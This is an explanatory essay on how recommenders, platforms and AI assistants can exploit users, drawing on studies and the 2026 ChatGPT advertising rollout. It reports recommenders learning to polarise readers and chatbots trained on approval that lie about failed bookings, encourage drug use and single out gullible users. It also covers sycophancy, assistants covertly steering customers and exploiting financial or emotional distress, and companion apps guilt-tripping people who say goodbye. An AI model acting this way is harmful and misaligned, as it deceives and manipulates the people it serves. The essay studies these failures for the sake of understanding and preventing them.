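Most of these tests also change the service for a small share of users and measure only those users, whose friends and favourite contributors see no change. They would therefore miss the loss described in Zhang's model, where some contributors may leave if everyone sees more ads. Cunningham and colleagues note that tests of chronological feeds missed any effect on the people who post. Hohnhold and colleagues add that tests on users can't show how advertisers or publishers will respond. Goli and colleagues think word of mouth had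 little effect on their results, because listeners rarely compare how many ads they hear, but they could not rule it out.

A platform could test whole cities instead of individuals. It would see the effects on friends and local contributors, but it would have few cities to compare and could not distinguish small effects from the ordinary differences between them.

For Pandora and Facebook, hidden losses would have to be large to make extra ads unprofitable. If time spent falls by less than 0.1% for each 1% increase in ads, the true fall would have to be more than ten times as large before extra ads reduced the total number of ads people saw. That threshold would be lower if ad prices fell, or if users learned to ignore ads as they did on Google. A gradual loss of contributors might never reach it. In a collapse like the one in Zhang's model, extra ads would seem profitable for a long period,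 then losses would pass the threshold within a few rounds.

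## Systems that change users or single out the vulnerable ones

In most of the cases so far, exploitation was profitable because something kept users from leaving or noticing, such as stored data, friends on the same network or a long record of good treatment. Even when nothing stops users from leaving, an agent can change them until they are easier to satisfy, give them a habit, or find the few who can't tell exploitation from service.

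Suppose the kettle shop's assistant keeps telling a customer about brewing temperatures, which the customer has never cared about. A year later the customer wants a kettle with six temperature settings, compares prices, and happily buys the $45 model. It is hard to say whether the shop has exploited this customer. A year earlier they would have rejected a plan to change their tastes, but now they may be grateful for it, as people often are for tastes they learned from others.

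### A recommender that polarises its readers

User tampering means changing a user's preferences or opinions so that the user yields more reward later. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) analyses it with a causal influence diagram, which maps how an agent's decisions can lead to its rewards.

In the simplest diagram, a recommendation affects the record of what the user clicked on, and that record determines the reward. But the record leaves something out. Imagine that Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends were in the photos. Their records are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for each user's opinions and interests. Since reading can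 change these, there is a second path to reward:

recommendation → user's opinions → later clicks → later reward

To benefit from this path, the agent only has to learn that some sequences of articles bring in more clicks later, and it can do that without representing anyone's opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" if the agent can influence users' opinions and would get more reward by doing so. By their definition, a trained recommender exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations never changed anyone's opinions.

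They then built such a recommender. It shows a simulated user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a reward of 1 for every click. It learns by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999, so late clicks count almost as much as early ones. One of its five training users, "strong left", has a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. When left-wing or right-wing users see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this effect from research that found seeing opposing views on social media can polarise people further.

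Suppose each opposing article raises that chance by a tenth. If the recommender starts by showing the strong left user a right-wing article, it loses 0.3 clicks on average. But the chance of a click on each of the next 29 left-wing articles rises from 40% to 44%, which adds 1.16 clicks. Thirty left-wing articles would bring in 12 clicks on average, while seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would bring in about 18.

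The trained recommender's policy had three phases, which look like this for a left-wing user.

| Part of the session | Articles the user mostly saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | Centrist and left-wing | The user's clicks reveal their leaning |
| Second quarter | Right-wing | Few clicks, but the user moves further left |
| Second half | Left-wing | More clicks than the same articles would have earned at the start |

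The recommender treated right-wing users the same way, with the political sides reversed. The simulation had no polarisation effect for the centrist user, and the recommender showed that user what they already liked. The recommender also used the three phases on partisan users who were not part of its training.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this policy with a simple rule that picks articles at random for the first third of the session and then stays with whichever source has the best click rate. The rule got about as much reward. They find this alarming because the algorithm settled on tampering each time they retrained it, even though a safer policy was nearly as good. The result also suggests that a company could have ruled out tampering here without losing much reward. The comparison is imperfect, however, because about three of the simple rule's ten random articles come from the opposing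 side and polarise the user by accident.

In this simulation, the agent changes how it treats the same user over time, but in an unusual order. It recommends unwelcome articles first and welcome ones afterwards. Anyone who checked only whether users liked their recent recommendations would conclude that the service was improving.

The researchers wrote the polarisation effect into the simulation, and they chose a version of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best policy with enough training. The result therefore shows that an ordinary algorithm will learn to tamper when tampering increases its reward, but not how often that would happen with real readers, who can also close the app.

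### When users can leave or push back

The master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) added the possibility that simulated users eventually quit, because they become less satisfied each time they see something they don't click on. Their political beliefs move towards content close to their own views and away from content far from them. Sparr trained three recommenders with a deep-learning version of Q-learning and compared them with a simple rule like the one above.

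| Recommender | Recommendations clicked | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 61% | 20% |
| Learner rewarded for any click | 60% | 15% |
| Learner rewarded only for clicks on extreme content | 59% | 18% |
| Learner rewarded only for clicks on moderate content | 51% | 23% |

The learner with the ordinary click reward changed users' beliefs only a little on average, mostly drawing users towards the two existing clusters of opinion. This differs from Kasirzadeh and Evans's result, perhaps because users could leave, because beliefs changed in a different way, or because deep Q-learning may not have found the best policy. The comparison doesn't show which of these explains the difference.

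The learner rewarded only for extreme content pushed most users to either end of the political spectrum. It first showed users who leaned slightly left or right content that matched their views, which made them more engaged and therefore easier to influence, and then moved to extreme content. This is close to a serve-then-exploit policy, and although Sparr chose the goal, the algorithm learned by itself to win users' trust first.

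Sparr sees the lost clicks and departures as a strong argument against using such a system. Overall, though, the polarising learner's click rate was only one percentage point lower than the ordinary learner's, and its departure rate only three points higher. The losses were much larger among centrists, almost half of whom left.

Users may also notice that a feed is changing them and cut back. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model a user whose opinion at each step is a weighted average of their original view, their current view and whatever the platform recommends. Suppose a user starts at −1, firmly against some proposal, and the platform always recommends articles at +1. If the original and current views each have a weight of 0.3 and the article has 0.4, a user who reads everything ends up at about +0.14, slightly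 in favour. One who gradually stops reading drifts back to −1. A user who cuts back only when their opinion has moved too far can keep the change within a limit they choose.

This protection doesn't require a regulator or the platform's cooperation. But it works only if people remember what they used to think and regard the change as a loss. The kettle customer who has come to love brewing temperatures, for example, would see no reason to cut back.

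### Estimating and penalising changes in taste

A company could instead check for tampering before it launches a recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a method for this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

The company first trains a model on its records of what it showed people and what they chose. The model infers users' tastes from their choices and learns how those tastes change. The company then lets a proposed recommender interact with simulated users and observes how their tastes change. Finally, it compares the result with changes it considers safe. Carroll and colleagues use two such benchmarks: no change at all, and the change that would occur if the user saw randomly selected content, which stands in for having no recommender.

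To compare them, the researchers score every item a user chooses by three sets of tastes: the user's current tastes, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if shown random content. A recommender that makes people love things they would otherwise have disliked does well on the first score and badly on the other two. The penalised version trains on the sum of all three scores rather than on current engagement alone.

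They tested the method on simulated users whose choices become more predictable, and therefore easier to satisfy, when their tastes move in certain directions.

| Recommender | Scored by current tastes | Scored by original tastes | Scored by tastes under random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

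The long-term recommender earned 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by changing users until its recommendations were worth nothing by their original standards. The short-sighted recommender changed users in the same direction, but less, so a low discount factor didn't prevent the change.

The penalised recommender's engagement is 30% lower, which Carroll and colleagues describe as only slightly lower. That puts it below even the short-sighted recommender. A company that earns money from engagement would lose revenue, so it might not adopt the penalty voluntarily.

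These scores use the simulated users' true tastes, which no company can see. When the researchers used only estimated tastes for training, the penalised recommender still did far better, with a true combined score of 15.5 against 3.4 for the unpenalised one. The estimates ranked the two correctly but put the unpenalised recommender's score at 7.2 instead of 3.4, so a company relying on them would have noticed the problem but underestimated it.

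The hardest question is which changes to allow. A music service that leads a listener towards a style they come to love would also incur the penalty. Carroll and colleagues accept this and treat their benchmarks as a cautious starting point. Kasirzadeh and Evans see the same difficulty with a related remedy, which is to reward the recommender according to a fixed model of what the user liked at the beginning. If someone became interested in politics through friends, the system would keep hiding political articles because its model was out of date.

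### Services that become habits

A service can also change how much people use it without changing their opinions. In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) model platforms that are free to join, earn money from the time people spend on them, and choose how addictive to be. A more addictive service is worth less to the user overall, but each extra minute on it is worth more, so people are less inclined to join but spend longer on it once they have.

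One interpretation is habit. Someone who has used the service for a while needs more of it to get the same satisfaction as before. Writing a for time spent and d for addictiveness, one of the paper's examples gives the user a benefit of

1 − e^−(a − d)

and a cost of 0.5 for each unit of time. If d is 0 and the user has plenty of time, they spend 0.69 units on the platform and gain 0.15. A platform with no rivals can raise d to 0.31. The user then spends 1 unit of time and gains nothing, but is no worse off than if they had never joined. The platform has increased its revenue by 44% and taken the user's entire benefit, although the user could have refused at any point before joining.

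Competition doesn't always help. The table applies the same example to users with different amounts of time available.

| Time available | Addictiveness, one platform | User's gain | Addictiveness, two platforms | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

When the user has only 0.6 units of time, a single platform gets all of it even if it is harmless, so it gains nothing by becoming addictive. With two platforms, each can take time from the other by being slightly more addictive, and the user ends up worse off than with one. When the user has 1 unit, a single platform can get more of the user's time by being addictive, so it becomes as addictive as it can. Adding a second platform helps in this case, because users can refuse to join whichever one is worse.

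Making a service more addictive is therefore profitable if the platform sells attention and either can get users to spend more time overall or must compete with rivals for the time they already spend. A platform that charged a flat fee and earned nothing from attention would choose not to make its service addictive at all. In the model, limiting how long people can use these services can also help them, because platforms then gain less from making the services addictive.

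The user's experience gets worse as the habit forms, but the platform never changes its conduct, because it chooses the design before anyone joins. Users in the model also foresee the habit and join anyway, so it is doubtful that the platform exploits them in the sense used here. Someone who didn't expect the habit would have a stronger complaint. Ichihashi and Kim point out that their model doesn't suit people who can join a service and use it carefully enough to avoid addiction.

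### Products that hide their flaws

Foresight matters even more in *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023). Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues study a platform that can predict which bad products a user will be slow to see through, and they call these products "glossy". A glossy product may look attractive or have drawbacks that appear only later, so for a while its user sees no sign that it is bad.

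Suppose a platform offers app subscriptions. A good app is worth $100 a month to the user and a bad one is worth nothing. Half of all apps are bad, and half of the bad ones are glossy. The user takes a month on average to discover that an app is bad, but if the app is glossy, that process starts only once the gloss wears off, after 20 months on average. The user knows all this but can't tell which kind of app they have.

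The platform can charge whatever the user believes the app is worth, which is $50 a month at first. As time passes without bad news, the user reasonably becomes more confident, so the price can rise to about $68 after three months and $78 after a year. If the app is glossy, the user pays these prices for something worthless.

Before platforms had detailed data, they knew no more than the user and offered whichever app looked best. Now they have seen how similar people reacted, so they know which apps are glossy for this user. Until bad news arrives, the user will pay the same for a glossy app as for a non-glossy one that looked equally promising at the start, so the platform's choice depends on how long each is likely to go without bad news.

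| Type of app | No bad news after 3 months | No bad news after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Not glossy, so probably good | 68% | 67% |
| Glossy, with gloss lasting 20 months on average | 90% | 58% |
| Glossy, with gloss lasting 2 months on average | 40% | Under 1% |

If gloss fades within a couple of months, the platform earns more by steering the user away from glossy apps, and its data help them both. If gloss lasts 20 months, a platform that looks only a few months ahead earns more from the worthless app. A very patient platform would still prefer the app that is probably good, since the user may keep paying for it indefinitely. But Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if gloss lasts long enough, the platform gains and users lose on average, however patient the platform is. Under some further conditions, a wider choice of products makes users worse off, because the platform is more likely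 to have a glossy product that looks as good as the best of the others.

All this depends on users not realising what the platform knows. If they did, they could treat any offer other than the most promising product as a sign of manipulation, and the platform's extra knowledge would be useless to it. Acemoglu and colleagues think most people don't understand how much platforms can predict, but they leave open whether users will eventually learn this. Their model also has only one platform.

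*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2024), a later version of the paper, gives mobile games as an example. Games such as *Candy Crush* and *FarmVille* attract people with sophisticated graphics and often let them win early, and the companies then use players' data to sell them in-game purchases. In independent work that the paper cites, Liu and others find that shared data can also help companies identify and exploit people who have trouble resisting temptation.

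A user of a glossy app pays more as their trust grows, so the terms get worse over time. But the app was worthless from the first day, so the user is exploited from the start, at a rising price. The platform also treats users differently, since an app that fools one group may not fool another.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Language models can learn to single out users based on what those users say about themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, other language models rated its replies, and the researchers trained it towards well-rated replies and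 away from badly rated ones.

The chatbot worked in four settings, and in each of them some harmful behaviour earned good ratings.

- In therapy-style conversations, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and approved if the chatbot encouraged them.
- When users asked for help with a booking, the booking tool failed, and users who heard about the error tended to give bad ratings.
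- Users asking for advice were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, they had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.
- On political questions, users approved of agreement.

Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the risks of smoking, and agreeing with extreme political views. Every user in these first tests rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy test with a mixed population. Most users came across as independent and gave sound advice good ratings, while a minority came across as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and approved of encouragement.

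Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour among them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Suppose 2 users in 100 approve only of encouragement and the other 98 approve only of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 approvals and encouraging everyone earns 2, but a chatbot that can tell the groups apart earns all 100. Exploiting even a small vulnerable group therefore adds some reward, and it loses none from other users if the chatbot identifies the group correctly.

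The result held when the researchers removed the explicit description of which users were gullible but left other differences between the two groups.

This is clear evidence that the chatbot treats users differently, but it is little evidence of a shift over time. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. In exploratory tests with up to ten steps, training was unstable and the chatbot did not become noticeably more harmful than with short conversations. The smoking case comes closest to a shift, because the chatbot's first reply changes what the user does, and that affects the later rating. A chatbot that can pick out dependent users might also be able to pick out long-standing ones, but the experiment included none.

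Standard tests for flattery and toxic language would have missed most of the damage. Scores often barely changed after training, and they didn't change at all when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing conventional safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, they had little effect on the therapy chatbot's behaviour, though they improved its test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking test, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

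The researchers also had the therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, so someone reading the reasoning might have seen the advice as a well-meaning mistake rather than a strategy. The researchers caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

The main weakness is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment shows what a chatbot learns if some people reward harmful advice, but not how many real people do. Williams and colleagues repeated the basic tests with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour again rose sharply. They also cite a study by Wen and others, who used human evaluators and found that training on human feedback made models better at misleading people about whether answers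 to factual and coding questions were correct. Together these results make it unlikely that the general effect is peculiar to one small model, but neither repeats the 2% result with real users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

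According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery yet and decided to launch.

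In this episode, a company's short-term measures favoured a model that served people worse, as they did in the tests at Facebook and YouTube. It is at most a case of exploitation, in which a system gained approval by telling people what they wanted to hear. Existing users saw a sudden change, but it came from a new version of the model and affected new users as well. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations could make the flattery worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory increased it in general. The effect of memory would be worth testing, because memory could let a chatbot treat existing users differently from new ones.

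Many users recognised the flattery and complained within days. The vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' experiment would have had no complaints from others to help them, because almost everyone else was getting good advice.

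## Advertising and selling in AI assistants

Advertisers have paid to reach ChatGPT users since February 2026, which makes ChatGPT the largest current case of an assistant that serves one group of people and earns money from another. There is less than a year of evidence from this case, but recent experiments show what assistants will do if a company tells them to sell.

### The first months of ads in ChatGPT

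OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called advertising a "last resort", according to Storyboard18. PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US* reports that he paused work on it in December 2025. But about six weeks later, OpenAI announced a test of ads. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's announcements. The March figures are from a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*, and the May changes are from Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*.

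| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 January | OpenAI publishes its advertising principles |
| 9 February | A US test begins with logged-in adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan |
| 26 March | Annualised revenue has passed $100 million, from more than 600 advertisers |
| May | US businesses of any size can buy ads directly, and can also reach people who are not logged in |
| August | Ads reach the UK, Japan, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea, then much of Europe |
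| 31 August | Annualised revenue reaches $1 billion |
| 16 September | OpenAI announces a test of ads that open a chat with a company's own agent |
| 21 October | Ads are available in 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns |

Annualised revenue is the current pace of sales projected over a full year, so OpenAI had not yet earned $1 billion from ads by August. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) also reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so ads were bringing in less than $1 a year per weekly user. A Go subscriber pays $96 a year. Many weekly users were on plans or in countries without ads, but the gap suggests that OpenAI has a lot of room to earn more from each person.

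The 100,000 figure in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* counts every advertiser that has ever run a campaign. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number at 20,000 in late August. It also gives the new country total as 83, but this looks like a mistake, since the 63 countries it reports for September plus the 26 additions make 89.

Outside measurements suggest that ads are already common in conversations about shopping. *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the marketing software company SE Ranking tried 50,000 prompts and saw ads on 25% to 30% of commercial queries, about as often as in Google's AI Mode. In September, *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) described ads becoming more common in retail conversations among American desktop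 users. The arrival of thousands of new advertisers could explain that rise even if OpenAI had not changed its rules.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) commits the company to labelling ads clearly, keeping them separate from answers, and never letting them influence what ChatGPT recommends. OpenAI also promises that advertisers will not get users' conversations, that users can turn off personalisation, and that it will always offer some way to avoid ads. The company says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead of revenue. In the first test, it excluded accounts it believed belonged to under-18s and kept ads away from health, mental health and politics.

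The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), a separate system turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching ads, and uses a language model to nominate candidates. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that an auction then chooses among them, weighting each bid by the ad's relevance. Suppose one kettle maker bids $4 a click with a relevance score of 0.5, and another bids $3 with a score of 0.8. In a standard auction of this kind, the weighted bids are 2.0 and 2.4, so the second wins. It pays $2.50, the lowest bid that would have matched its rival. The weighting means advertisers have to pay more to show people ads that don't interest them.

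This arrangement only partly supports the promise about answers. A company that keeps ads out of the system that writes answers could still consider ad revenue when it trains that system or chooses between versions of it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI does this, but *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that users could not find out if it did, because they have no access to the training data or process.

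The promise about time spent also covers only one way to increase ad revenue. OpenAI charges advertisers when people see or click on their ads, so it could earn more by attracting more shopping questions, without lengthening anyone's visit.

The information used to choose ads in ChatGPT varies by country. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the US test matched ads to the current topic, past chats and earlier reactions to ads. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) instead describes ads chosen from the current conversation, not from past chats or memories. Where OpenAI uses past chats, its ad system has far more information about established users than about newcomers. It could use this information to show established users more relevant ads or, in principle, to work out which of them are easiest to sell to.

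### What OpenAI has published about trust

On 26 March, after about six weeks of testing, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads. At the end of August, it said its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong". Neither statement gives a figure, defines the measures or describes a comparison group. The August statement is also weaker, because the measures could have fallen and still been strong.

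OpenAI has been more specific about results for advertisers. For example, *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) relays that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less to win a customer through ChatGPT than through its usual search ads.

The statements about trust may well be true. Labelled ads below an answer are a modest change, and people on Pandora and Facebook reacted only weakly to extra ads. But Pandora's listeners took more than a year to react fully, so a six-week result can't rule out a slow loss of trust.

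### The dispute over incentives

OpenAI's main argument for ads is that ChatGPT is expensive to run, and ads let people who can't or won't pay use better models with fewer limits. It also says that ads help small companies compete, and that it does not depend on ads alone because it earns revenue from subscriptions and businesses. In research on Facebook, simulated users were worse off paying for a subscription than seeing ads, which offers some support for the first argument.

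The economist Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI as the test began, after two years as a researcher there. In a *New York Times* essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.* (2026), she wrote that she does not consider ads unethical and expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's principles. But she worried that ad revenue would give the company strong reasons to override those principles later. She noted that Facebook once promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, then let those promises lapse. She also thought the stakes were higher with a chatbot, because people who believed ChatGPT had no ulterior motive have told it about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs. Her proposed alternatives included having businesses that profit from AI subsidise free access, and giving an independent body binding power over the use of conversations.

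Hitzig's argument is about what happens as revenue grows, so several months of compliance neither confirm nor refute it. OpenAI has not publicly withdrawn any of its January principles, but it has extended the programme to people who are not logged in. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced larger visual ads, which first appear while ChatGPT is generating an image.

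OpenAI also plans to let businesses interact with users in "more native ways". In advertising, "native" usually describes ads that take the form of the content around them. The clearest example so far is the Sponsored Agent, which OpenAI announced in September in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. OpenAI labels this conversation and keeps it separate from the user's original one (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*).

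The Next Web (2026) had warned in April that ads in dialogue form could obscure the difference between advice and selling more effectively than anything Google or Meta had tried. However, OpenAI had announced in January that people would soon be able to ask questions about an ad, so the format was consistent with its stated plans. Users also have to choose to talk to the business. OpenAI could test whether they remember, several messages later, that they are talking to a seller.

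### What rival assistants have committed to

Anthropic made the firmest promise among the major companies to keep ads out of its assistant. *Claude is a space to think* (2026) said that Claude would have no sponsored links beside conversations and no advertiser influence on its answers. Anthropic left room to change the policy and said it would explain its reasons if it did. It earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers, so it gives up less revenue by keeping the promise than a company with hundreds of millions of free users would.

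Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Google had no plans for ads in its Gemini app, but this statement of intent does not bind the company. Google does show ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. The AI search company Perplexity experimented with sponsored follow-up questions, but the *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that it was phasing out ads for fear of losing users' trust. Meta has used conversations with its assistant to personalise ads on Facebook and Instagram since December 2025, so an assistant can support an advertising business without showing ads itself.

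These differences give users alternatives to switch to and give OpenAI a reason to protect its reputation. But none of the promises is a contract with users, and an assistant without ads can still exploit people in other ways, such as making a subscription hard to cancel.

### Why introducing ads is not exploitation in itself

An ad takes some of the user's attention in exchange for a service that costs money to run. OpenAI announced ChatGPT's ads in advance and labels them. People who object can pay for a plan without ads, switch to another assistant or, on the Free plan in the US test, turn ads off and accept fewer daily messages. Most of ChatGPT's users already accept similar terms from search engines, and many would probably have joined even if OpenAI had announced the ads at the start, so the change seems to pass Doctorow's test.

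Covertly favouring an advertiser's product in the answer itself would fail the same test. People who ask an assistant for advice expect it to be genuine, and few would accept a free adviser if they knew it was working for the seller. There is room for gradual change between these two cases. A user might accept one ad below an answer but not five, or ads based on today's question but not on something they confided a year ago.

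### An assistant told to promote certain books

OpenAI's rules forbid ChatGPT to promote advertisers' products in its own answers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well an assistant could promote products this way. In the study, 2,012 American eBook readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search engine or one of four versions of a chat assistant, assigned at random. The assistants ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

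A randomly selected fifth of the books counted as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant showing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
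| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Most of the low scores come from people who noticed nothing. With the openly persuasive assistant, only 22% of participants reported any bias, but 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

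Moving from a search page to a chat alone made little difference. The instruction to persuade caused nearly all of the effect, and the five models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded. Labels and a warning reduced the share choosing sponsored books by less than six percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

The assistants praised sponsored books and linked them to the reader's tastes. They also undersold other books by describing them briefly and flatly or adding caveats. Readers were more likely to choose sponsored books in conversations where the assistant undersold the alternatives more. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics.

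Persuading people does not necessarily exploit them, and here the harm was probably small. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no worse than the others. Participants could also give up their book for $1, and those the assistant had persuaded did so about as often as anyone else. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. A company that promoted its most profitable products instead of random ones might do more harm.

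The experiment also bears on OpenAI's trust measures. Participants were more satisfied with the chat assistants than with the search engine, even when the assistants were steering them. If people can't tell when an assistant is steering them, their reported trust could stay high even when it is doing so. Salvi and colleagues studied a single session and note that repeated use could strengthen the effect or make people suspicious.

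### Assistants with a goal the customer can't see

Steering someone towards a different novel is fairly harmless, but *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants would recommend an option they considered worse for the customer. In its example, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. One model recommended the refund all 20 times. After the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

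The researchers repeated this with 15 models in 540 everyday situations, including insurance, housing and health. They first recorded which option each model preferred and kept only cases with a clear preference. Then they added one sentence to the company's hidden instructions, giving the assistant the goal of getting the customer to choose the other option.

Fourteen of the 15 models substantially followed the instruction. Among the nine models that anyone can download, the instruction raised the share of replies pushing the company's option from 14% to 54%. The share reached 69% when the researchers offered the model points for success and told it to think about the customer's beliefs, wants and fears. Three Gemini models complied with the plain instruction in 87% to 91% of replies. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction.

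Jiang and colleagues also measured whether the models singled out vulnerable customers. Each customer message came in two versions, for example one saying "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and one saying that money was not an issue. If an instruction to sell makes an assistant use customers' finances to pressure them 15 percentage points more often when they are poor and 5 points more often when they are not, the targeting effect is 10 points. Among the downloadable models, the effect was 10.4 points for financial strain and 6.7 for emotional distress. The models did not single out people with no one to ask, and they put slightly less pressure on people who said they knew little about the subject than on people who said they knew a lot.

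Altogether, 12 of the 15 models used distress or money worries in this way. One sentence from the company was enough to make them do it, whereas the chatbots trained on users' approval had to learn it from users' reactions. A company could add that sentence only for accounts more than three years old, and the same model would then serve new customers and exploit established ones. Neither study tested this, but it would take little engineering.

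The customers in these tests were invented, so the results show what the models wrote, not how people responded. For evidence on people, Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and others in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. If 20% of people would otherwise have chosen the inferior option, this would raise the share to between 56% and 67%. Jiang and colleagues also cite a study of 10,101 people by Akbulut and others, which found that the models most inclined to manipulate are not reliably the most effective at it. How often a model pushes a product is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it would do.

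GPT-6.1-sol's refusals are encouraging because they show that a capable model doesn't have to follow a seller's instructions to act against the customer. The models in the book experiment all complied, but they had much less reason to refuse, since they were asked to promote one good novel over another.

Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to detect exploitative replies, with only partial success. The best classifier was 79% accurate when given the reply alone. General-purpose language models asked to judge the replies averaged at most 62%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The classifiers did worse on kinds of vulnerability absent from their training data.

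It was harder still to tell whether a sales push came from the company's instructions or from the model's own habits. When the company had told the assistant to hide its goal, a classifier trained only on open selling scored 53%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Training on several styles of instruction raised the score to 84%. An investigator could therefore catch many bad recommendations but still struggle to prove who was responsible for them.

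### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companies that sell subscriptions or attention may want to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. The apps responded to roughly four in ten with an emotional appeal, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. One of the six, the wellbeing app Flourish, made no such appeals, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

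In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these appeals increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The appeals also made people feel more manipulated, more inclined to stop using the app and more likely to criticise it to others, effects a company would miss if it measured only session length.

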